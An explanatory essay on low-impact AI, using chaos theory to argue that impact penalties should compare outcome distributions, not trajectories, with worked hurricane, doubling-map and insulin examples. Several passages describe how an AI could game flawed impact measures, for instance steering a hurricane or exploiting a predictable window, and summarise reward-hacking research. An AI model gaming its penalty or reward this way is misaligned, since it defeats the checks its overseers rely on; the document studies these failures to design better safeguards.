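# Changing a chaotic trajectory without changing its statistics: weather, climate and low-impact AI

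## The butterfly-effect objection and the reply from statistics

Low-impact AI is a proposal in AI safety research to build a machine that does its owners' task and otherwise leaves the world as it would have been. Its proponents hope to make a powerful system safe without first writing down everything that people value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the idea "domesticity" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 14*, part of a reading guide to the book, describes a domestic AI as one whose goals limit the range of things it tries to interfere with. Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called much the same idea "reduced impact".

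Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, motivate low-impact AI with orders that sound harmless. A very capable AI told to filter spam could do so by shutting down the internet, and one told to cure a patient's cancer could kill the patient and every cell in the body. The standard remedy is to add exceptions, such as not killing or imprisoning anyone, but the list has to grow as the AI becomes more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein would instead penalise the AI for any important change to the world, so that it filters a few more messages and stops there. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, connect this with a test case from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cells, on a plate "and do nothing else", which is the part of the task that low-impact research addresses.

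"As it would have been" implies a comparison with a baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. The outside variables, which are the quantities the task does not call on the AI to change, must match this baseline. For a spam filter, the air pressure in Dhaka is one such variable. The strictest version of the requirement is an exact-state rule, under which every outside variable must have exactly the value it would have had in the baseline.

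No AI can obey that rule, because a working computer warms the air around it, the warm air moves, and after some weeks the weather is different everywhere. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger. This alters the weather, which delays a conception by seconds, so a child with different genes is born and history changes. The article *Low impact*, from the AI alignment site Arbital, describes an even smaller effect, the faint gravitational pull of a twitching thumb on atoms at the far side of the galaxy.

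If the exact-state rule is a prohibition, then, it forbids the AI from doing anything, strictly speaking even idling. If the rule is a penalty, it has the opposite problem and doesn't constrain the AI at all. Suppose two plans score 10 and 7 on the task and each incurs the maximum penalty of 1,000 because each disturbs everything. The totals are −990 and −993, so the first plan still wins and the penalty hasn't affected the choice. *Low impact* points out a worse version of this problem. When any act rearranges the whole atmosphere, a hurricane that the AI causes on purpose is penalized no more than a stray breeze.

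### How fast a small difference grows

The physics behind the objection comes largely from Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Campbell (2025) in *National Geographic*, Lorenz reran a weather program in 1961 with one of its dozen variables entered as .506 instead of .506127, a change of about one part in four thousand, and got a dramatically different forecast.

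In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) worked out the mathematics for systems that a list of numbers describes completely. The values of those numbers at one moment are the system's state, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The exact sequence of states the system passes through is its trajectory. The laws in the paper are deterministic, so exactly one trajectory runs through each point. Lorenz proved that if such a system stays within bounds and never repeats itself, its motion is unstable once the start-up effects have died away, meaning that two states that differ imperceptibly may end up far apart. This sensitivity to starting conditions is the defining mark of a chaotic system. His example used three variables to represent the overturning of a fluid layer with a fixed temperature difference between top and bottom. He was more cautious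 about the atmosphere, because nobody has observed it for long enough to be certain that it never repeats. Lorenz (1975) went further, holding that in general two or more nearly identical states of the atmosphere will eventually evolve into widely differing ones.

The 1963 paper also contains a toy rule simple enough to check by hand. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 if it is below one half. If the number is above one half, the rule doubles it and subtracts the result from 2. Each result becomes the next starting number. The gap between two numbers that start close together doubles at every step until it is no longer small. A gap of one millionth grows to the size of the whole interval in only 20 steps, because 20 doublings multiply it by a little over a million.

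Mathematicians express such growth with the Lyapunov exponent, usually written λ. It is the average rate, over a long run, at which a vanishingly small gap between two trajectories grows. While a gap that starts at $\delta_0$ remains small, its size after a time $t$ is roughly

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0 e^{\lambda t},$$

so it reaches a size $\Delta$ after a time $t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(\Delta/\delta_0)$. A positive exponent means exponential separation. For the toy rule λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

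In *Predictability*, the talk with the butterfly in its subtitle, Lorenz (1972) put the doubling time of small errors in the large-scale weather pattern at about three days, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.23 per day. Suppose that an AI's cooling fan shifts the pattern by a millionth of a degree, and that two unrelated days of the same season typically differ by ten degrees. The gap has to grow ten-million-fold, which takes some 23 doublings, or 70 days. After that, the weather with the fan is no more like the weather without it than two random days of that season are like each other. A fan a thousand times gentler would delay this by only another 30 days, so building a quieter machine doesn't solve the problem.

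Seventy days is a rough estimate. Growth slows as the gap gets large, which makes the time longer. But a fan disturbs the air on a very small scale, which makes it shorter, because according to Lorenz errors at that scale double in hours or less. He also thought, with less confidence, that such errors reach the large-scale pattern within a day or so. The objection depends only on the order of magnitude, which is weeks or months.

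Lorenz never answered yes to the question in his subtitle, whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas. He observed that the flap acts on a tiny volume of air, and that its influence might spread only where the air is already turbulent, or might fail to cross the equator. No one can test this on the real atmosphere, because no one can disturb it and also see what it would have done undisturbed, so the evidence consists mostly of pairs of computer simulations.

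Researchers still disagreed in 2024 about what "butterfly effect" means. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, argued that Lorenz meant something stronger than the sensitivity of his 1963 model. On this reading, errors in the smallest eddies spoil the forecast of large weather systems within a fixed time, however small the errors are. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, replied that a butterfly cannot cause a tornado, because molecular dissipation dominates at so small a scale, and that this question is separate from sensitivity to starting conditions.

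The butterfly-effect objection to low-impact AI does not depend on whether something as small as a butterfly can change the weather. Friction may well damp out the air movement from one cooling fan, but any useful AI also changes what people do, such as when they drive to work and which factories run, and those changes are large disturbances.

### Weather and climate

Lorenz answered the objection in the same talk that made the butterfly famous. He proposed that over the years "minuscule disturbances neither increase nor decrease the frequency" of tornadoes and other weather events. At most, they may change the order in which the events occur. He reasoned that if a flap can cause a tornado, it can equally well prevent one, and that there are millions of other butterflies. In 1963 he had made a related remark, that the statistics of turbulent fluids often behave regularly even when the details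 are irregular. Statistics here means the probabilities and averages of a system's states, not the particular states that occur. Three ideas from the study of chaos make this distinction precise.

An attractor is the set of states to which a system settles and among which it then moves. Lorenz's three-variable model has one, though he did not use the word. Trajectories that began well away from it soon arrived at the same thin, folded set of surfaces. Dissipation brings them there by shrinking a cloud of starting states to 0.00007 of its volume in the time of a typical circuit, even as the cloud stretches along the surfaces and neighbouring states separate. The Earth's weather likewise stays within a small part of the range of conceivable states. A butterfly may affect whether a July afternoon in Texas is dry or stormy, but it will not bring the temperature to forty below zero.

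How often a system visits each part of its attractor can stay fixed even while its state keeps changing, as the toy rule shows. If we spread a million numbers evenly between 0 and 1 and apply the rule once, the numbers that land between 0.2 and 0.4 are those that started between 0.1 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 0.9. They make up a fifth of the total, as before, and the share in any other interval is also unchanged. Almost every number has changed, but the numbers are still evenly spread. A distribution that the dynamics leave unchanged in this way is called an invariant measure.

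A system can have more than one invariant measure. The toy rule takes two thirds to two thirds, so "always two thirds" is an invariant measure too, but it is useless because any start slightly to either side soon wanders off. The useful one is the physical measure, which gives the long-run frequencies seen from typical starting points. For the toy rule, that is the even spread. As long as the conditions that drive it stay fixed, climate is the physical measure of the weather, which includes how often it rains in July and how hot the hottest week tends to be.

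Measuring how often something happens requires many cases, but there is only one Earth. Ghil and Lucarini (2020), in *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change*, count this among the main obstacles to understanding the climate, which they describe as a forced, dissipative and chaotic system. Researchers work around it with an ensemble, which is a set of runs of one model from slightly different starting states. Palmer writes that weather services typically use about 50 runs. The chance of rain shown on a phone comes from these runs, so if 15 of the 50 have rain on a given day, the chance is 30 per cent. The runs mostly agree about tomorrow, but a few months out they have scattered over the attractor, and the share with rain is the climate's usual frequency of rain for that time of year.

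If every run is restarted with one extra butterfly, months later it rains in a different set of runs, but still in about 15 of the 50, give or take about three by chance. Nobody could tell from the count that a butterfly had been added. A one-off nudge, meaning a single small change to the state that leaves the laws and conditions as they were, changes the trajectory but not the statistics. A lasting forcing, such as decades of added carbon dioxide, can change the statistics too.

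### The reply, and the choices it leaves

The distributional rule applies this reply to AI. It requires an AI to keep the probabilities of outside variables nearly the same, but allows their values to differ from what they would have been. An AI that warms its room will change next month's weather, but it still follows the rule because rain next month is as likely as it was before.

Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate the reply with an example. On the morning of an extremely close election, an AI cooks breakfast for a capricious voter and serves apricots when it might have served biscuits. Partly for that reason, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. Although the breakfast decided the election, Armstrong and Levinstein hold that it should not count as high impact, since many minor things could have swung such a close race. They ask what changes anyone could have predicted beforehand.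 If, given everything known that morning, Alice had a 50 per cent chance of winning after either breakfast, the choice did not change her chance. But if the AI had learned that apricots would give Alice a 90 per cent chance and biscuits 10 per cent, it could choose the government by choosing the breakfast. The rule would then forbid it to serve apricots, whether to sway the election or by accident.

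Others have reached the same view of the butterfly without considering AI. *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, a philosophy paper, rejects the philosopher Barry Loewer's reading of the example, on which the flap can change the probability of a storm, and argues that the mathematics of chaos does not support it. The essay *Does butterfly affect?* imagines a chaotic system under constant slight noise and argues that one more disturbance typically does not shift the whole ensemble of possible worlds detectably above that noise. Greater intelligence does not obviously change this. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that a small initial uncertainty makes some predictions about a chaotic system impossible for any intelligence, though the statistics of the motion may remain predictable.

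The weak point is the word "predicted". *Low impact* suggests that a rule counting only foreseeable effects seems to confuse what we know about the world with the world itself. It raises the question of whether such a rule would allow someone to release a poison as long as they didn't know whom it would hurt. A carefully written distributional rule can catch that case, because the expected number of poisonings rises even if no victim can be identified, but a rule that looks only at each person's tiny individual risk might miss it.

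The rule must therefore specify a baseline, the outcomes whose probabilities will be compared with that baseline, and the level of detail. It must also say whose probabilities count, because a breakfast whose effect the voter's neighbours couldn't predict might give a better-informed AI a way to influence the outcome. The rule has to separate one-off nudges from lasting changes in conditions, because the comparison with climate covers only the nudges. Finally, it must set how large a shift in the statistics is too large and how to detect such a shift with a finite number of runs.

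The writer also has to check what kind of system each outside variable belongs to. Some systems have statistics that jump at a threshold or depend on where the system started. In others, such as elections, small accidents have permanent effects. If an accident gets Alice elected, she stays in office for years, whereas the weather over Texas loses all trace of a butterfly. Some harms also leave every listed probability unchanged, and the writer must either accept them or forbid them by some other rule.

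## Writing the rule as a difference of probabilities

A distributional rule compares the world in which the AI runs with the world in which nobody switched it on. The rule can require the AI to estimate the probability of an outcome in each world and then subtract one probability from the other, or to estimate how different the two worlds will be. These instructions sound similar, but only the first gives a usable rule in a chaotic world.

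### Estimate first, subtract afterwards

Suppose a hurricane will strike exactly one of 100 coastal towns next season, and every town is equally likely to be hit. An AI spends the winter sorting mail, and the warm air from its computer alters the weather enough to change which town the hurricane strikes. Town 37 had a 0.01 chance of being hit without the AI and has a 0.01 chance with it. The difference is zero, as it is for the other 99 towns, so the AI has obeyed the rule.

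The AI gets a very different answer if it compares the two worlds directly. By hurricane season the weather in one world is unrelated to the weather in the other, so the towns hit in the two worlds are like independent draws from the same 100 names, and they match one time in 100. The hurricane therefore has a 0.99 probability of striking a different town, though nobody can say which, and a penalty on that probability is almost at its maximum.

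Suppose instead that the AI can steer hurricanes and sends this one to town 37. That town's chance of being hit rises from 0.01 to 1, a difference of 0.99. The direct comparison also gives 0.99, because the hurricane would have hit town 37 anyway one time in 100. The direct comparison therefore penalizes a deliberate strike no more than warming a room.

Let $H_1$ be the town the hurricane strikes if the AI runs and $H_0$ the town it strikes otherwise. The direct comparison is $P(H_1 \neq H_0)$. The distributional rule uses $|P(H_1 = i) - P(H_0 = i)|$ for each town $i$. The direct comparison also depends on how outcomes in the two worlds pair up, which nobody can observe. The distributional rule needs only the two separate distributions, each of which we can estimate from an ensemble of simulations.

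A penalty on the expected distance between outcomes can be even worse, because it can give the AI a reason to take control of the hurricane. Suppose the towns are numbered in order along a straight coast, and the penalty is the average distance, in towns, between where the hurricane goes and where it would have gone. Two towns drawn at random are 33.3 places apart on average, so an AI that only warms its room is penalized 33.3. An AI that aims the hurricane at town 50 is penalized only 25, because a town in the middle of the coast is nearer, on average, to wherever the hurricane would have gone.

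Statisticians know how to correct an expected distance for variation that was there anyway. Aleksić and Milošević (2025), in *Two-Sample Testing with Missing Data via Energy Distance*, describe a measure for deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from one distribution, $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from the other, and $\rho$ is the distance between two outcomes, the energy distance is

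$$D = 2\,\mathbb{E}\rho(X,Y) - \mathbb{E}\rho(X,X') - \mathbb{E}\rho(Y,Y').$$

For the AI that reshuffles the hurricane, this is 2 × 33.3 − 33.3 − 33.3 = 0. For the AI that aims the hurricane at town 50, it is 2 × 25 − 0 − 33.3, or about 16.7. So a rule can use distances between outcomes, provided it subtracts the spread within each world.

It is easy to write the wrong order by accident. In their review, Naiff and Goel ask for a measure of predictable impact, but their example of a penalty is the expected size of the largest gap between two lists of features, one describing each world. If each feature records whether the hurricane struck a particular town, this penalty is 0.99 both when the AI reshuffles the hurricane and when it aims it.

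Armstrong and Levinstein use the same order in one of their proposals, which would make the AI's existence undetectable decades later. The AI imagines a reasoner with unlimited computing power and estimates the expected gap between the probabilities this reasoner would assign with and without the AI. A reasoner able to compute the weather would give every town a probability of 0 or 1 in each world. For any one town, the chance that the hurricane strikes it in exactly one of the two worlds is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0198, so the expected gap is 0.0198 rather than zero. Adding up the gaps for all 100 towns and halving the total gives 0.99 again. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that such a reasoner might always detect the AI, and as a fallback they consider how much data it would need. The rule's answer therefore depends on whose probabilities it uses, even when it subtracts in the right order.

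### Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty and baseline

Their main framework gives the AI a single quantity to maximise,

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ is its score on the task, $R$ measures its impact on the rest of the world, and $\mu$ is the weight on the impact. They put an upper limit on $u$, and one that is not too hard to get close to, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact by an even more enormous score. A paperclip maker might earn points for its first thousand paperclips and none after that.

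To calculate $R$, the AI needs probabilities for a world in which it never ran, so there must be a real chance of that world. Armstrong and Levinstein send the start signal through a wire that crosses a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They write $X$ for the event that the signal gets through. The AI can then compare $P(A \mid X)$, the probability of any outcome $A$ if the signal gets through, with $P(A \mid \neg X)$, the probability of $A$ if it doesn't.

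A random switch has an advantage over a human decision. If a manager chose whether to start the AI, an idle AI would be evidence of other things, perhaps a budget cut or a war, and the two worlds would differ for reasons unrelated to what the AI does. A randomly blocked signal is evidence of almost nothing else. The designers can also make a blocked signal as rare as they like, because the probability of an outcome given $\neg X$ doesn't depend on how probable $\neg X$ is, as long as $\neg X$ is possible.

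If the signal fails, the designers will probably try again, so the baseline world "without" the AI becomes a world with the same AI a little later. Armstrong and Levinstein point to separate techniques for making the AI ignore such later attempts. They would also seal the AI in a box, mainly so that nobody outside can tell whether it is running. Otherwise, news that it had done something could affect economic policy or AI research, and then even a harmless act would have a large impact.

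Later researchers have mostly chosen a baseline in which the AI is present but does nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that doing nothing is not always safe. If the AI is driving a car on a motorway, the car crashes in the baseline. A baseline in which nobody ever started the AI avoids the crash if a person would have been driving instead.

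### Sorting worlds into cells

The AI can't compare the probabilities of complete descriptions of the world, down to the last atom. Every such description either includes the running AI or doesn't, so its probability is zero in one of the two cases. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore use coarse-graining, which groups worlds into the same cell when they agree on a chosen list of variables to a chosen precision. Besides the air pressure in Dhaka, their list includes the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing prices of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think constraining a superintelligent AI would take millions or billions of such variables.

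The variables are included because an AI that took over the world would be bound to disturb some of them, so they need not matter in themselves. Nobody has to measure them, since the AI uses its own best estimates. Their definitions can be crude, because the same definition applies in both worlds. Closing prices, for example, can be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire. But the list must leave out anything tied too closely to the switch, such as the AI's own electricity use, which would immediately reveal whether the AI was on. The electricity use of the whole county is acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

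With $c$ standing for a cell, their measure of impact is

$$R = \max_c \,\bigl| P(c \mid X) - P(c \mid \neg X) \bigr|,$$

the largest change in the probability of any one cell. This is the right order of subtraction. If the 100 towns are the cells, $R$ is 0 for the AI that reshuffles the hurricane and 0.99 for the one that aims it.

Coarse-graining would not have been enough without that order. Lindner and colleagues note that chaos can also affect coarse variables, such as the weather on a particular day. The town that a hurricane strikes is a coarse variable, and the direct comparison still failed on it.

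### Why the largest change in a cell is a poor measure

The formula for $R$ works well with 100 cells but fails badly with the billions of variables that Armstrong and Levinstein recommend. The failure follows from simple arithmetic on their formula, though they don't discuss it.

Suppose that without the AI the world is equally likely to end up in any of a billion cells, and that with the AI it is equally likely to end up in any of a billion others. People might be alive in every cell of the first set and dead in every cell of the second. Yet each cell's probability changes by only one in a billion, so $R$ is one in a billion.

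The total variation distance avoids this. It is the largest change in the probability of any event, where an event can be any collection of cells:

$$TV = \max_A \,\bigl| P(A \mid X) - P(A \mid \neg X) \bigr| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \,\bigl| P(c \mid X) - P(c \mid \neg X) \bigr|.$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the example, "everyone is dead" is an event made up of a billion cells, and its probability goes from 0 to 1.

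$R$ can be tiny after a large change even when the two distributions partly overlap. Thirty independent yes-or-no variables, each as likely to be yes as no, define about a billion equally likely cells. Suppose one of the variables is whether a war breaks out, and the AI makes war certain without affecting the other 29. Every cell with a war doubles in probability, from about one in a billion to two in a billion, and every cell without one drops to zero. The total variation distance is 0.5, because the probability of war has gone from 0.5 to 1, but $R$ is only about one in a billion.

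| What the AI does | Chance that the outcome differs | Largest change in one cell ($R$) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffles the hurricane among 100 towns | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Aims the hurricane at one town | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Makes war certain, with 29 other variables unchanged | almost 1 | one in a billion | 0.5 |
| Moves the world to a different billion cells | 1 | one in a billion | 1 |
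| Forces the world into one cell out of a billion | almost 1 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

$R$ comes near 1 only if the AI forces the world into a single cell, which means controlling every variable on the list at once. $R$ can't exceed the highest probability that any cell has in either world. A longer list makes smaller cells, so it tends to make $R$ smaller. Armstrong and Levinstein expect longer lists to constrain the AI more, since the AI would have to satisfy all the constraints at once. That would be true of a rule that checked each variable's probabilities separately, but not of this formula.

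A tiny $R$ also makes the weight $\mu$ almost impossible to set. Suppose task scores run from 0 to 1. A harmless plan scores 0.6 and has no impact, while a catastrophic plan scores 1 and moves the world to a different billion cells. For the harmless plan to win, the catastrophic plan's penalty, $\mu$ times one billionth, must be more than 0.4, so $\mu$ must be over 400 million. At that weight, a plan that raised the probability of a single cell from one in a billion to one in a million would get a penalty of about 400, hundreds of times the maximum task score. With total variation distance in place of $R$, a weight of 1 would be enough to rule out the catastrophic plan, and the penalty for the tiny shift would be a millionth of a point.

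Another measure in the same paper nearly fixes the fault. It uses a large collection of utility functions, which are different ways of scoring how good a world is. For each function, the AI calculates the difference between the expected score given $X$ and the expected score given $\neg X$, then takes the largest difference across the collection. If the collection contains every function with values between 0 and 1, this largest difference is the total variation distance, because one of the functions scores 1 for worlds with a war and 0 for the rest.

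Armstrong and Levinstein also consider comparing only the shapes of the two distributions, such as their spread and number of peaks. They warn that an AI might thoroughly manipulate the future and still give its distribution the right shape. For instance, the shapes are identical when the AI moves the world to a different billion cells.

### Ratios in place of differences

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers often compare distributions by ratios. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

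$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c P(c) \ln \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}.$$

Armstrong and Levinstein show that this divergence is useless on exact worlds. Let $P$ be the distribution without the AI and $Q$ the distribution with it. The event "the AI is off" has probability 1 under $P$ and 0 under $Q$, so the ratio of the probabilities is infinite, and so is the divergence, whatever the AI does. They suggest that bounded measures of divergence might do better, but leave the question open. A bound alone is not enough, because total variation distance, which never exceeds 1, always equals 1 on exact worlds, whether the AI's act is harmless or disastrous.

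Leaving the AI's own state off the list of variables removes this particular infinity, but the divergence is also infinite whenever the AI makes a possible outcome impossible. For example, aiming the hurricane at town 37 reduces the other 99 towns' chances of being hit to zero. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ in this example gives a finite divergence, the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. Anyone writing a rule based on this divergence therefore has to specify the order of $P$ and $Q$.

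The chi-squared divergence also uses ratios but grows much faster than Kullback-Leibler as they increase. Let $P$ now be the world with the AI and $Q$ the world without it. The divergence is the average of $P(c)/Q(c) - 1$ over outcomes drawn from $P$. Aiming the hurricane scores 99, compared with 4.6 for Kullback-Leibler and 0.99 for total variation. Making war certain scores 1, compared with 0.69 and 0.5. Someone writing the rule who most fears that the AI will bring about something that was once very unlikely has a reason to prefer chi-squared, while someone who cares equally about every percentage point of probability should prefer total variation.

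### What researchers have built

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, compared distributions in a working test. SafeLife is a grid game in which living cells spread and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, and an AI has to build or clear patterns without wrecking others nearby. Some boards contain devices that create new cells at random. Wainwright and Eckersley let the game run on after the AI has finished, record how often each square holds each type of cell, and do the same for a copy of the game in which the AI never moved. The score is the earth-mover distance, the least work needed to turn one pattern of densities into the other, as if they were piles of earth. They reject a comparison with the single state that would have followed if the AI had done nothing, because they say it doesn't work in chaotic environments.

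The results match the distinction between weather and climate. The AI loses little for disturbing a randomly churning region that soon regrows, because the densities hardly change, and loses more for breaking a delicate repeating pattern that never recovers. But this is a score for testing an AI after training, not a penalty that the AI works to reduce. Later work didn't fully adopt it even as a score. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) uses the same game and a closely related distance, but compares the final board with the one board that would have developed naturally. This exact-state comparison makes sense only for patterns whose undisturbed future is predictable.

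Lindner and colleagues restated the distributional rule as a penalty in 2021. The penalty would be some divergence between two distributions: $p(s_t \mid A)$, the probability of a state at time $t$ given the AI's actions, and $p(s_t \mid B)$, its probability given the baseline actions. Each is averaged over all disturbances that don't come from the AI. They knew of no one who had implemented this penalty. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), methods for avoiding side effects still typically penalise deviations from a baseline state or trajectory.

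*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a closely related penalty for a different purpose, to stop AI systems from reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring well on an imperfect measure of success while doing badly at the real task. The penalty is the chi-squared divergence between the situations the AI gets into and those that an existing, trusted way of behaving leads to. No formula gives this divergence directly, so the paper trains a second network to tell the two sets of situations apart and uses that network to estimate it.

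In one of their tests, an AI gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and its imperfect reward puts too much weight on saving money. An AI that gives slightly less insulin each time behaves almost like the trusted policy at every step, yet its patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in actions left patients no better off than the trusted policy did, with a score of −74.8 thousand on the true measure compared with the trusted policy's −72.6 thousand. With the penalty on situations, the score was −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand of an AI trained on the true measure itself. A distributional rule should likewise compare the probabilities of outcomes rather than the probabilities of the AI's actions.

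It may still be impossible to find a good weight for such a penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine starting with a very large $\mu$, under which the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that a million small reductions might have no effect and the next might make the AI dangerous, with no useful behaviour in between. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a test of whether a good weight exists. In each of four small grid games, the researchers trained a cautious policy, a policy that gamed the reward and a policy that did what the designers wanted. They looked for any weight at which a penalty like Laidlaw and colleagues' would rank the desired policy above the other two. In one game there was no such weight in any of ten training runs, whichever divergence they used. In the other three games,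 the best results were three, six and ten runs out of ten.

That is weaker evidence against a distributional rule than it may seem, because the penalty in those games covers everything the AI does, including the task. A policy that does the task well is therefore penalized for it. A rule limited to outside variables would not penalize that. But the test does show that a sensible distance and baseline don't guarantee a usable penalty weight.

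Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, also uses differences of probabilities, in a proposal for insuring AI agents. An agent would pay a toll before each action that affects the outside world. The insurance contract lists the outside things that count, such as ledgers, databases, messages to third parties and legal commitments. An action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for the next state of at least one listed item (its transition kernel), compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't freely and instantly undo the change. The butterfly effect causes no difficulty here, because the weather is not on the list and the definition covers only the next step. But the definition sets no minimum size, so a change in probability of one in a trillion would count.

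To set the toll, Chen correctly calculates the risk of loss if the agent acts and the risk under a safe substitute before subtracting the second from the first. The contract fixes the substitute in advance (saving a draft instead of sending an email, for example), so the agent's operator can't pick whichever one gives the lowest toll. But each risk is a single number for the total loss, so the toll can miss changes in who suffers it. Suppose a hurricane is equally likely to hit any of 100 towns, and would do $1 billion of damage in any of the first 99 and $100 million in the last. The expected loss is $991 million if the agent leaves the hurricane alone and $100 million if the agent steers it to the last town. If risk is measured by expected loss, the toll for steering is negative. Chen pays no subsidy for reducing risk, so the agent can act without charge, even though this raises the last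 town's chance of being hit from 0.01 to 1.

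## Why chaos separates trajectories but not distributions

As long as the same laws govern both worlds, the total variation distance between their distributions cannot grow, whether or not those laws are chaotic. The gap between two trajectories can grow, and in the example of the cooling fan it grew ten-million-fold. If the distance between distributions could grow like that, an AI that shifted tomorrow's chance of rain by one in a million might shift next spring's by a half, and the distributional rule would be as hopeless as the exact-state rule.

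### Why the distance cannot grow

Let $P$ be the distribution of the outside world's state when the AI finishes acting, and let $Q$ be the distribution at the same moment in the baseline. From then on, both worlds follow the same law $F$, which takes a world in state $x$ to state $F(x)$ one step later.

Pick any event $A$, such as rain in Dallas. It rains in Dallas after the step if and only if the world was in one of the states that lead to rain there. Write $F^{-1}(A)$ for that set of earlier states. The probability of rain after the step is then $P(F^{-1}(A))$ in one world and $Q(F^{-1}(A))$ in the other. Since $F^{-1}(A)$ is itself an event, and total variation distance is the largest difference in probability for any event,

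$$\bigl| P(F^{-1}(A)) - Q(F^{-1}(A)) \bigr| \le TV(P, Q).$$

The same holds for every event $A$, so the distance after the step is at most the distance before it. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of steps.

Chaos cannot increase the total variation distance between the distributions with and without the AI's action. If the AI has changed the probability of rain next spring, it has already changed, by the same amount, the probability that today's state is one that leads to rain next spring. The set of such states may be extremely intricate, but it is one of the events that total variation distance already takes into account.

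Random noise makes no difference either, because we can treat it as drawn in advance, with the same odds in both worlds, and count it as part of the state. Information theorists call the general result the data-processing inequality, because it applies to any processing that doesn't depend on which world the data came from. That includes coarse-graining, so coarse-graining two distributions never increases the distance between them.

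Santos Gutiérrez and Lucarini (2019), in *Response and Sensitivity Using Markov Chains*, use the same fact to study how systems such as the climate react to disturbances. Their main tool is the transfer operator, which turns the distribution of states at one time into the distribution at a later time. They note that this operator is a contraction, which here means it never moves two distributions further apart.

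The proof works only if $F$ is the same in both worlds. If the AI keeps acting, or leaves a heater running, $F$ differs between them and every step can add new distance between $P$ and $Q$. $P$ and $Q$ must also leave out the AI's own state, or the distance starts at its maximum.

### The doubling map

The doubling map is simple enough that we can calculate both kinds of gap exactly. It takes a number from 0 up to 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 goes to 0.6 and 0.6 goes to 0.2. We can picture the numbers as positions around a circle of circumference 1, where 0.999 and 0.001 are close together.

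Suppose we know only that the starting number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $2^{-10}$ (about a thousandth). The AI nudges the number up by $2^{-20}$ (about a millionth). The ranges with and without the nudge overlap except for a sliver at each end. Without the nudge, the number has a chance of $2^{-20}/2^{-10} = 2^{-10}$ of lying in the bottom sliver, where the nudged number can't be. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore about 0.001.

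Each step doubles both the ranges and the slivers, so the distance between the distributions stays the same for nine steps. At the tenth step, the ranges with and without the nudge each cover the whole circle exactly once, though they begin at slightly different points. Both numbers are now equally likely to be anywhere on the circle, so the distance between their distributions is exactly 0. The two trajectories are still only a thousandth of the circle apart, and they need another nine steps to reach opposite sides.

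| Step | Gap between the trajectories | Distance between the distributions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.00003 | 0.001 |
| 9 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.5 | 0 |

(At step 20 a nudge of exactly $2^{-20}$ comes full circle and the trajectories coincide. This is an accident of using a power of two. After a nudge of exactly one millionth they never meet.)

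Binary notation explains the sudden drop. Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, and removing the whole part deletes the digit that crosses the binary point. We know the first ten digits of the starting number are all 0, and each later digit is a coin flip, so after ten steps only coin flips remain. If we add a fixed amount to an endless string of coin flips and remove any whole part, we get another string of coin flips.

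The distance between the two distributions can fall to 0 even if it starts at its maximum. Suppose we know the start to within $2^{-20}$ and the AI nudges it by 1/768, over a thousand times as much. The two ranges don't overlap, so the distance is 1. After eight steps the nudged number is a third of the circle away from where it would have been, and anyone who knows the start can foresee this. The distance stays at 1 up to step 18, falls to two thirds at step 19, and is 0 from step 20.

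So from step 8 to step 19, the nudge makes a large difference that a forecaster could predict. Halving the forecaster's uncertainty lengthens this period by one step. The weather has a similar period. A disturbance that is large compared with forecasters' uncertainty can change the chance of rain next week, though not the chance of rain on a given day next year. If a rule compared probabilities only at some distant date, an AI could exploit this period without breaking the rule.

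### Where the difference goes

The distance fell to 0 because the doubling map merges states. Both 0.1 and 0.6 go to 0.2, and afterwards it is impossible to tell which of the two a number came from.

The deterministic laws in Lorenz's 1963 paper don't merge states, because exactly one trajectory runs through each point. Every event today therefore has a matching event tomorrow with the same probability. This keeps the total variation distance between two distributions over exact states constant, since that distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Dissipation doesn't change this, because it brings states closer together without making any two of them equal.

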